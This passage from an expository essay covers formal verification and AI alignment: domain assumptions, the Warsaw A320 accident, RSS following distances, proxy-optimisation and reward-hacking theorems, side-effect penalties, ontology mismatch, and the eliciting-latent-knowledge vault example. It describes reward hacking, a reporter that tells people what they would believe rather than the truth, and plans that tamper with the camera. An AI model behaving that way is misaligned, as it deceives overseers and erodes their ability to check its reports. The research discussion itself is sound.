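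That would make many assumptions safer, but it wouldn't have prevented the alarm at Thule. Physicists in 1960 knew that the moon reflects radar, since the US Army had bounced signals off it in 1946, and astronomers could predict to the minute when it would rise. The designers left the moon out. The objects around a radar station can't be derived from the laws of physics alone, so a proof also needs facts that somebody has to collect by observation.

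Another difficulty is that the Standard Model has terms for fields and particles but none for "missile" or "person". Proving from physics that a robot never hits a person would raise Smith's problem again, because the designers would have to define, in much longer formulas, which arrangements of particles count as a person, and then check that definition against actual people.

Nobody can calculate from particle physics how well a tyre grips wet asphalt, so engineers measure the grip and put the number into a simpler model. Any proof that uses the number relies on it as an empirical assumption, even if the measurement is very accurate.

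Omohundro's best point is that engineers can design a system so that simple models fit it, instead of having to model whatever they find. Chip makers do this when they follow layout rules that keep transistors behaving like ideal switches. The approach works well inside a sealed chip but is harder on a public road, where engineers design the car but have no control over the weather or the other drivers.

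### Stating the assumptions

In the 1990s, Michael Jackson, a British software consultant, and Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, developed a scheme that uses three kinds of statement to write down the assumed link between formal terms and the physical world.

- The requirement, *R*, is what people want to be true in the world.
- The specification, *S*, is what the machine must do at its boundary with the world, in terms of its inputs and outputs.
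- The domain assumptions, *K*, are what people take to be true of the world regardless of what the machine does.

The designers then have to show that

*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*,

which means that the requirement follows logically from the assumptions and the specification together.

John McCarthy had separated outputs from outcomes in much the same way during the dispute over Fetzer. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) imagines a program that tells pilots when to land. Even if the program meets its specification, a safe landing also depends on working sensors and radios, obedient pilots, sound aircraft, and the absence of aircraft that aren't using the system. In Jackson and Zave's scheme, these conditions all belong in *K*.

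Jackson and Zave use "designations" to tie the terms in *K* and *R* to things in the world. A designation pairs a formal term with a description, in ordinary language, of how to recognise what the term stands for. For the warehouse robot, one might read, "*near* is true when any part of a living person is within 1 m of any part of the robot or its load." Designers can define other terms formally from the designated ones, so they need only a few designations. A proof checker can't check a designation, so a person has to read it, look at the warehouse and judge whether it is clear enough to use.

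A designation links a formal term to the physical world for human readers. The robot's link is its scanner, and *K* has to include a statement that the two links agree, for example that the scanner never reports more than the true distance.

Writing *K* down doesn't make it complete. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its inside between 3 and 6°C. A customer could put a running toaster in it, turn it upside down or unplug it, and then complain that it breaches the contract. The supplier could exclude each of these uses by name, but would never finish the list. Ladkin makes a similar point about human operators. A proof of the specification "if the operator follows certain rules, then the system is safe" can be completely rigorous, but getting operators to follow the rules is a separate problem.

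### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and one passenger died. An A320 slows down after landing by using wheel brakes, reverse thrust and spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings. Full spoilers or reverse thrust in the air could cause a crash, so the aircraft's systems allow them only on the ground. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

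- The spoilers extend if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deploy only if both shock absorbers are compressed.

Call the condition for the spoilers *G*. In Jackson and Zave's scheme, a simple version of the reasoning is:

- *R*: the spoilers can extend when, and only when, the aircraft is on the ground.
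- *S*: the spoilers can extend when, and only when, *G* holds.
- *K*: *G* holds when, and only when, the aircraft is on the ground.

*R* follows from *K* and *S* in one step.

The control tower had warned the crew of wind shear, a sudden change of wind, so they flew a faster approach, following the flight manual. They descended through 50 feet about 20 knots above the normal recommended speed, with a strong tailwind. The right landing gear touched the 2,800 m runway 770 m from its start, and the left gear touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. In between, the pilots tried to brake, but the braking systems did not respond. *G* was false because the left gear was carrying no load and its wheels were not on the runway. When the left gear came down, the spoilers and reversers deployed, with 1,275 m of runway left. The wheel brakes started working about four seconds later. The investigators attribute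 this delay to the 72-knot condition in their history of the flight, but in their technical description they give a different threshold for the brakes. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

The system obeyed *S* throughout, so a proof that it would obey *S* would have been correct. Part of *K* also held, since *G* was never true while the aircraft was in the air. The part "if the aircraft is on the ground, then *G* holds" seems to have failed.

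Whether *K* failed depends on the designation of "on the ground", the English sentence that defines the term. If an aircraft with one wheel on the runway is on the ground, *K* was false for nine seconds. If both main landing gears must be down, *K* was true throughout, and the mistake was in *R*, which kept the spoilers from deploying when the crew needed them. Formal work on *K*, *S* and *R* cannot settle whether those nine seconds were a model gap or a requirement gap.

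The rule has no obvious fix. Requiring only one compressed shock absorber might have let the spoilers extend earlier at Warsaw, but it could also let them extend on an aircraft that drops hard onto one wheel and bounces back into the air. The designers had to choose between risking late extension and risking extension in the air. The delay was only one cause of the crash, along with the speed, the tailwind and the water on the runway.

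### The safe distance between two cars

A constant can also hide something important. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, proposed driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because a neighbouring car on a busy motorway can always swerve into it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, and they base their rules on the legal duty to take reasonable care.

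One rule sets the distance a car must keep from the car ahead. Suppose the rear car is travelling at *v*ᵣ and the front car at *v*_f. In the worst case that the rule considers, the front car brakes at a rate *b*_max. The rear car takes a time *ρ* to respond, during which it accelerates at a rate *a*, and then brakes at only *b*_min. The smallest safe distance is

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b*_min − *v*_f² / 2*b*_max,

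or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s², then *d* is 15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 m.

The proof that this works is short. When the gap shrinks to *d*, the rear car has to respond within *ρ* and then brake at *b*_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. By the definition of *d*, it can't hit the front car in that time. If it has stopped, it may not start again until the gap is safe, and then the same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks to *d*. The rear car therefore never hits the front car, provided the front car never reverses or brakes harder than *b*_max. Shalev-Shwartz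 and colleagues extend the argument to several lanes, with similar rules for sideways movement, and prove that there are no collisions if every car obeys the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof for one car behind another.

The formula has no term for friction. If rain halves both braking rates, to 2 and 4 m/s², the safe distance becomes about 151 m. If the rear car still uses the dry-road constants, it will calculate that 83 m is safe and follow at that distance. If the front car then brakes as hard as the wet road allows, the rear car could hit it at about 16 m/s, or nearly 60 km/h. The safe distance rises to about 207 m if the front car has just reached a dry stretch and can brake at 8 m/s² while the rear car can manage only 2 m/s².

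The theorem still holds despite the crash, because it assumes that the rear car can brake at 4 m/s². Under RSS, the rear car would also be to blame, because it didn't respond as the rules require. The theorem guarantees that a car won't be to blame if it follows the rules, which this car couldn't do on this road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the constants can be set differently for wet roads, ice and snow, and they want regulators to decide on reasonable values. But then a rain sensor, a weather report or an estimate of tyre grip has to determine which constants apply, and the proof about following distance doesn't cover that choice. Very cautious constants would avoid the problem, but cars would have to keep further apart. If the rule allowed for a front car that could stop instantly, the safe distance on a dry road would be about 139 m, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note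 would not allow a normal flow of traffic.

Mobileye has built RSS into its self-driving systems. RSS also influenced IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022. The standard sets out the kinds of assumption that safety models for automated vehicles should make about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead may brake, but it doesn't set numerical values for them.

A monitor can check whether the numbers are right while the car is driving. *Slow Down, Move Over* translates its formal model into Python code, runs the code in a simulator, and uses monitors derived from the model to measure how well the simulation agrees with it. The simulator is also a model, as Smith would point out. On a real car, a similar monitor could detect that the brakes were delivering 2 m/s² when the rule assumed 4, but only once the car was already braking, 83 m or less from the car in front.

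## Mathematical models of optimisation when variables are left out

The moon at Thule and the rain on the road caused trouble by coincidence, because nothing in those systems was searching for what the designers had left out. Many AI systems, however, search possible behaviours for the one that scores best on some objective. If the objective omits something people care about, the best-scoring behaviour may make that thing worse. Researchers have built mathematical models to find out when this happens and how much people can lose.

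### An objective that omits some attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a human who can change the world only through a robot. The state of the world is a list *s* of *L* numbers, one for each attribute she cares about. They make these assumptions:

- Her utility *U*(*s*) is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- Only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible. The function *C* is continuous and also increases with every attribute, so all the attributes compete for the same resources.
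- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The robot's objective mentions only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. It is continuous and increases with each attribute it mentions.
- The robot changes the state gradually, and its score on the objective approaches the highest possible value.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves in its Theorem 1 that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective doesn't mention is at its minimum in that state.

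To prove it, suppose that some unmentioned attribute *k* is above its minimum in the final state. Lowering *k* slightly would free resources, because *C* increases with *k*. The robot could use them to raise a mentioned attribute slightly without breaking the resource constraint. Its score would go up, since the objective increases with that attribute and ignores *k*. So the final state didn't have the highest possible score, which contradicts the last assumption.

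The proof doesn't depend on how much the human values *k*. Even a tiny gain in a mentioned attribute justifies the exchange.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The last two are hard to measure, so the designers put only the first two into the objective. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7). If it raises the first two attributes together and lowers the other two together, always using the whole budget, it passes through these states:

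| State | Score on the objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility drops below its starting value of 16 only in the last 1% of the objective's range, so early results would give the designers good reason to trust the objective. Choosing a different pair of attributes wouldn't have helped, because every pair leads to a final utility of 14.1. But designers who started from a state with a utility of 10 would have ended better off.

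### How large the loss can be

The loss in this example is small because no attribute can go below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it has no limit. They call optimisation *u*-costly if pushing the objective to its highest possible value always brings true utility down to *u* or lower in the end. According to the theorem, these two statements are equivalent:

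1. For every number *u*, the set of all *s* with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact, which means that it is closed and that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity within it. (This set ignores the attributes' minimums.)
2. For every number *u*, every continuous and strictly increasing objective on fewer than *L* attributes, and every unmentioned attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that optimisation is *u*-costly if the minimum of *k* is below *B*.

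The step from the first statement to the second starts with the set of possible states worth at least *u*. Because this set is compact, one state in it has the highest score on the objective. If the minimum of *k* is low enough, the robot can still lower *k* from that state and raise a mentioned attribute, as in the proof of Theorem 1. The resulting state is possible and has a higher score, so it must be worth less than *u*.

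Suppose utility is the sum of four attributes, and an attribute at level *x* uses e^*x* units of a resource, of which 4 are available. Lowering an attribute then always frees some of the resource, whereas under a sum of squares an attribute far below zero would use more of it. The best state is (0, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 0. If the two attributes missing from the robot's objective can fall to −10, the robot takes them there and raises the other two to about 0.69 each, for a utility of about −18.6. If they can fall to −100, the other two still reach only about 0.69, and utility is about −198.6.

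The first statement tends to hold when attributes have diminishing returns, so trades that are worthwhile at first eventually stop being so. Much of what people want seems to fit this description. The assumption that attributes can fall without limit is less realistic, but for some attributes, such as a worker's health, falling to the minimum would still be catastrophic.

### Objectives that mention everything

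An objective can include every attribute and still oversimplify what people want, as Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that increase with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. If the range of possible states is bounded, optimising some objective of this kind drives true utility down to a level *η* or lower if and only if true utility is *η* or less in at least one state where no attribute can rise unless another falls.

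In the recommender, (10, 0, 0, 0) is such a state, and it is worth only 10. Even a simple mistake in the weights can greatly reduce the total value. If the objective includes all four attributes but counts advertising revenue ten times as heavily as the others, the system ends near (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), for a total of about 12.8, which is worse than if the objective left out diversity and well-being altogether.

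Cross and colleagues also prove that an objective can match people's values in every state except one and still lead to the worst outcome. In their example, an AI system controls two railway switches. Its objective matches people's values for three of the four settings but assigns the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. They stress that their theorems show only that such objectives exist, not how likely training is to produce one.

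In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. Their lower bound is *D*/*p* bits. *p* is a capable agent's chance of success when it tries to bring about the outcome it can achieve most reliably. *D* is how far the required level of safety exceeds what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective.

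If those two levels are 0.5 and 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, *D* is about 4 bits. With *p* at one in a million, the designers would need at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, a tiny fraction of the data developers use to train AI systems. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real figure is astronomically larger, because an outcome is an entire future history and any particular history is almost certainly unreachable.

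Their theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version lets an agent generalise perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes but not between them, and they argue that this changes little. They leave other forms of generalisation to future work. This omission is probably the weakest point of the argument, since someone who learns that people dislike being crushed by one kind of load can infer a good deal about other kinds.

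### When one objective can stand in for another

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high reward. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If a proxy and the true reward are unhackable, a change of policy that increases the proxy reward never decreases the true reward.

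In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the reverse. This makes the robot's reward and the owner's a hackable pair. If the robot's reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, even though the reward still ignores the kitchen.

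This second result depends on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. Suppose that it can also act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns a reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, earns 0.9. The first policy earns more reward, but it gives the owner 1 clean room instead of an average of 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general for environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the agent can slightly adjust the probability of every action independently. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem still applies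 when the set is restricted to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones. If the set of policies is finite, however, every reward function has at least one unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently and does not give them all the same value.

This result is more general than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's because it needs no assumptions about resources or diminishing returns. Its conclusion is weaker, though, because it shows only that a conflict between the two rankings exists, and the agent may never encounter it. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, since it also counts harmless conflicts. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty.

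### Goodhart's law

Researchers often describe these results as versions of Goodhart's law. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control. Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

How badly a measure fails depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an error. In this model, if the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal (the error follows a power law with a thicker tail), the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the options with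 the highest scores. Selecting harder for a high score then makes the outcome worse. A measure can therefore do well in ordinary tests, which seldom reach those extremes, and still be dangerous to maximise.

### Constraints and objectives

A safety specification is a constraint, which a system either satisfies or doesn't. Once the warehouse robot is never near and fast at the same time, it can't improve its score by satisfying the specification further. Dalrymple and colleagues say it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure", so they don't allow specifications that rate the world on a scale with no upper limit. Theorem 1 would not apply to a system that only satisfied its specification, but the specification still wouldn't protect the attributes it doesn't mention.

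But people usually build systems to maximise performance while satisfying the specification, and then the argument behind Theorem 1 applies again. Suppose an attribute is left out of both the performance measure and the specification. If the system can lower it and use the freed resources to improve performance without violating the specification, the system isn't yet in its best permitted state. The attribute is therefore at its minimum in that state, unless the specification blocks every such exchange.

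Suppose the recommender maximises advertising revenue, and its specification says that engagement quality must be at least 5. It ends at (8.66, 5, 0, 0), which is worth 13.7, and a proof that it satisfies the specification would be correct. If the designers also require diversity to be at least 5, it ends at (7.07, 5, 5, 0), which is worth 17.1. The new requirement helps a lot, but community well-being is still 0.

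In the warehouse, an optimiser might choose the height of each stack to maximise the goods delivered per hour. A 2 m stack holds a quarter more than a 1.6 m stack, and the specification permits both. The optimiser would therefore choose the 2 m stacks, which can topple under hard braking, unless toppling loses more deliveries than the extra height gains. The designers' proof would remain valid, but the robot would now routinely carry loads that can topple, where previously this depended on how somebody happened to load it.

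Optimisation can also exploit errors in the predicates that the specification does contain. Suppose a planner generates 1,000 plans, 100 of them harmful. A check for "harms nobody" passes every safe plan, but each harmful plan also has an independent 1% chance of passing by mistake. Someone who picks at random from the plans that pass gets a harmful one about once in 900 tries. Now suppose the harmful plans are also the fastest, because they skip precautions, and the planner always picks the fastest plan that passes. It then picks a harmful plan whenever at least one passes, which happens about 63% of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy for a predicate such as "harm" can match people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it under optimisation, so a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning.

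Some tasks avoid the problem. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of proving a precisely stated theorem, where passing a sound proof checker is the same as succeeding. More search does no harm in this case because no invalid proof can pass.

### Stopping early

In the recommender example, the designers would have done best to stop optimising halfway. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this for finite sets of policies and outcomes. For any limit on how much information an objective can contain, however small, some objective within that limit, optimised to a limited extent, does better than the best policy chosen without any information. The proof assumes that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilisers, which choose from the top-scoring fraction of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring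 one.

A designer still has to know when to stop optimising, which Marklund and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) offer more guidance in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Maximising the proxy minus a regularisation term, which keeps the new policy close to the base policy, then gives a provable lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Staying close to the base policy also rules out some of the most valuable new behaviour.

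### Penalising side effects

Another remedy is to stop the robot from changing anything its objective doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the unmentioned attributes stay fixed and the objective values the others as the human does, any gain in the objective is an equal gain in true utility. This prevents losses in utility but may also prevent gains. In the recommender, holding diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units, so revenue and engagement can't both rise. If the objective mentions revenue and diversity instead, the system can move from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 1, 5, 7) and raise utility from 16 to 18.

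To hold the unmentioned attributes fixed, a designer needs a list of them, and a designer with a complete list could have put them in the objective. Researchers therefore penalise change in general. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two such penalties. Relative reachability penalises actions that make other states harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation penalises actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, on the theory that such actions probably affect people's actual goals.

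The designer must also decide what to compare the result with. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) explains that using the starting state can penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause. Using a world in which the agent never acted avoids that, but can penalise the agent many times for one action. The paper therefore compares each action with doing nothing at that step.

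Penalties can also discourage useful work. In *RLVP* (2026), training on a penalty with no reward for completing the task reduced success to zero in every run. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied AI agents that do favours for one another, where some favours can harm a team that isn't present. A penalty reduced the rate of harm among those risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the overall rate of favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic feedback that identified the code behind any broken tests reduced the rate of harm to 20.7% and raised the rate of favours to 87%.

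A more basic limit is that a program can compute a side-effect penalty only from the variables in its model. The warehouse robot's model has no variable for whether the stack is upright, so the penalty would not count a toppled stack as a change. The penalty extends protection from the predicates in the specification to everything in the model, but not to anything outside it.

### Updating the objective

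Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let the human revise the objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, this guarantees no more than the starting utility, because the robot might destroy a large amount of an unmentioned attribute for a negligible gain before the human can react. They therefore assume an "efficient" robot, which lowers unmentioned attributes only as much as necessary.

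The sensitivity of an attribute is the extra utility from a small increase, divided by the extra resources that the increase uses. If the objective mentions the *J* attributes with strictly the highest sensitivities, and values them as the human does, then any improvement in the objective also improves true utility, as long as the state stays close enough to where it started. In the recommender, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5 at (1, 1, 7, 7), while diversity and well-being have 0.07. The designers' objective was therefore right at the start, but stopped being right at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal and the designers should have switched the system off.

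Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. At each interval, the human gives the robot an objective that includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all other attributes fixed. If the utility *U* is concave and the resource constraint *C* is convex, this process converges to the best possible state.

These guarantees require the human to observe the whole state and to know how much every attribute matters, including those she couldn't list at the start and notices only once they get worse. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for her to respond and must not interfere with the updates. Marklund and colleagues' theorems cover only objectives fixed in advance and don't establish when updating would prevent a catastrophe.

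Updating works better for a gradual decline in well-being than for a falling stack, where the first sign of trouble may be an injury. Updating a verified system also requires a new proof. If the warehouse designers add a rule about loads after an accident, they can't rely on it yet, because their old proof doesn't cover it.

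## When the AI's concepts differ from those in the specification

If the warehouse designers add a rule about falling loads, the rule has to refer to something in the robot's world model. When they write that model themselves, they can give it a variable called *upright*, and they know what the variable stands for. But many AI systems learn their world models from data, and nobody labels the parts. Such a model may predict events in the warehouse very well with concepts that don't line up with *upright*, "person" or "harm". This is an ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts an AI system uses to represent the world and those in which people state what they want. ("Ontology" here means the set of things and properties that a model contains.)

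### An agent that makes diamonds

The LessWrong article *ontology identification* introduces the problem with an imaginary agent whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to define, because diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. In the agent's world model, every atom is a basic object with a type number, and carbon is type 6. The programmers can then write a goal that counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects.

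Later, experiments lead the agent to adopt nuclear physics. Its new model has protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 objects, so nothing counts toward the goal. A sensible person would decide that the type-6 objects had always been atoms with six protons, and would keep pursuing the same goal. The article calls this step "utility rebinding" and offers no formula for it. The step also involves a choice about values. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons, and the old goal doesn't specify whether diamonds made from it count.

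Restricting the agent to models in which the world is made of indivisible atoms doesn't help. It still has to explain the results of quantum experiments, and its simplest explanation may be that an enormous computer, itself made of such atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the world outside that computer, and it is hard to guess what it would do in ours.

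A safety rule can fail in the same way. Suppose people have proved that the agent obeys the rule "if an object is a diamond, never destroy it", with "diamond" defined in terms of type-6 objects. After the change of physics, nothing in the model is a diamond by that definition, so the rule holds whatever the agent does. A vacuity check, which looks for parts of a specification that play no role in the proof, could catch this if somebody reran it after the change, but it couldn't supply the new definition.

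According to the article, such trouble will probably arise long before any AI system discovers new physics, because an agent may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. The article also considers an agent that asks its programmers whenever it is unsure. But the agent must first identify its programmers, and if its definition of "programmer" mentions carbon atoms, that definition has failed too.

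### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an early method for translating an agent's goals from an old model to a new one. The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor reading whose probability depends on the state. The agent's utility function assigns a value to each state of the old model, and the method calculates values for the states of the new one.

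1. Write each model as tables of probabilities. For each action *x*, the table *T*ˣ gives the chance of moving from any state to any other. The table *A* gives the chance of each sensor reading in each state. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one.
2. Consider a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map φ⁻¹ that goes the other way. The second need not be a true inverse of the first.
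3. Check how well each model can stand in for the other. To predict the new model's next state, translate the current state into the old model, take the action there, and translate the result back. Do the same in the other direction, and compare the predicted sensor readings as well.
4. Measure every mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*. This is 0 when two distributions are the same, and large when the substitute gives a low probability to something the original considers likely. Choose the two maps that minimise the total,

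 Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹),

 where the operations apply from right to left.
5. Give each new state the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it.

The third step resembles the condition for a sound abstraction. Both compare the result of making a transition and then translating with the result of translating first and then making the transition. The soundness condition requires one result to include the other, whereas De Blanc's version measures how far apart they are.

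Suppose the old model has two states for the robot's load, *upright* with a value of 1 and *fallen* with a value of 0. The only action is to drive gently, which leaves the load as it was. A tilt sensor reads "steady" 90% of the time when the load is upright and 20% of the time when it has fallen. The robot then learns a new model with states called 1 and 2, and the sensor reads "steady" 20% of the time in state 1 and 90% of the time in state 2. If φ matches state 1 with *fallen* and state 2 with *upright*, and φ⁻¹ does the reverse, every term in the total is 0. If both maps instead pair state 1 with *upright* and state 2 with *fallen*, the total is about 7.2 bits. The method therefore gives state 2 a value of 1, as the designers would want.

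De Blanc tested the method on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four cells at first and then five. A program started from random maps between the two models and improved them in small steps. The best of its ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right end. The program also found several other maps that no small change could improve.

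De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. The two-state example shows two more weaknesses. Without the tilt sensor, the two states have the same structure. The method uses only the structure of the models, so the correct map and the swapped one both score 0, and the method could just as well give the fallen load a value of 1. If the sensor instead sometimes reads "leaning" in a third state of the new model, and the old model gave that reading zero probability, the total is infinite for every map and the method can't rank them.

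A more serious problem is that each new state's value is an average of old values. If the new model distinguishes a load that has fallen on the floor from one that has fallen on a worker, the second can't score below 0, the old value of any fallen load. The method can carry old distinctions into a new model, but people have to add any that the old model lacked.

### The pointers problem

De Blanc starts from a model in which every state already has a value, but nobody can write down such a model for everything people care about. *The Pointers Problem* (2020), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes why this is hard. People care about things they infer from sense data, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, and care little about the data itself. A latent variable is one that a model contains but nobody observes directly, and Wentworth claims that human values are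 functions of latent variables in people's own models of the world. People also want these variables to actually have good values, whether or not they ever find out. For example, someone may want a person who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never learn whether that person is.

A latent variable in one model may match nothing in another. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are. An AI system with an accurate model has no variable for the happiness of ghosts, so it has nothing to improve. If it adopts her model instead, it will make bad predictions. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, a person's latent variables refer to, if they refer to anything. Some surely do. "Tree", for example, refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth,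 and even an alien could notice that studying one tree yields information about others.

Having people rate outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an AI system shows people pictures from possible worlds, and they give low ratings to worlds where the news shows mass graves. The system may conclude that killings should stay out of the news. People could rate the system's actions instead, but they can't foresee all the effects of an action, and some actions may not fit their concepts at all. A premodern thinker, for example, couldn't have fit genetic engineering into his model of the world.

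Jackson and Zave's designations don't solve this problem. A designer can check the designation of *near* by looking at the warehouse. But to tie *near* to a learned model, she must also link the designation to some pattern of numbers inside the AI system, and she can't check that link by looking at the warehouse.

### The guarded diamond

Even if the AI system has an internal variable for something people care about, people still need a way to read it. The best-known account of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond, with a camera and many devices that an AI system controls. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera's recent video and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. The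 system then searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people.

A plan can look good on video because it keeps thieves out, or because it swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. The predictor has to distinguish these plans internally to predict the video correctly, so it contains information about the tampering that people would like to extract.

Developers could add a second output to the predictor, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter. It reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Developers would train it on situations simple enough for people to label with confidence, and hope it also answers honestly in harder ones.

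Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's model that corresponds to the diamond's position and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator looks up which points contain the diamond and checks whether they are in the vault. A human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

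| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | No | No | Yes |

The training data can't favour the translator over the simulator, because every label records what a person believed after seeing the plan and the video. Both reporters match the correct labels, but only the simulator also matches the wrong ones. If 200 of 10,000 labels were wrong, the translator would have 200 training errors and the simulator none, and adding more labels of the same kind wouldn't remove the simulator's advantage.

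Better labels help only up to a point. Somebody could tamper with the vault in ways that would fool an onlooker, then label the results truthfully. Those labels would rule out a reporter that imitates the onlooker, but not one that imitates a more careful person who checks for every trick people know. AI assistants could teach people new tricks, but training may find useful knowledge with much less effort than people need to learn it. People could also adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the video, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief, which would again be an ontology mismatch.

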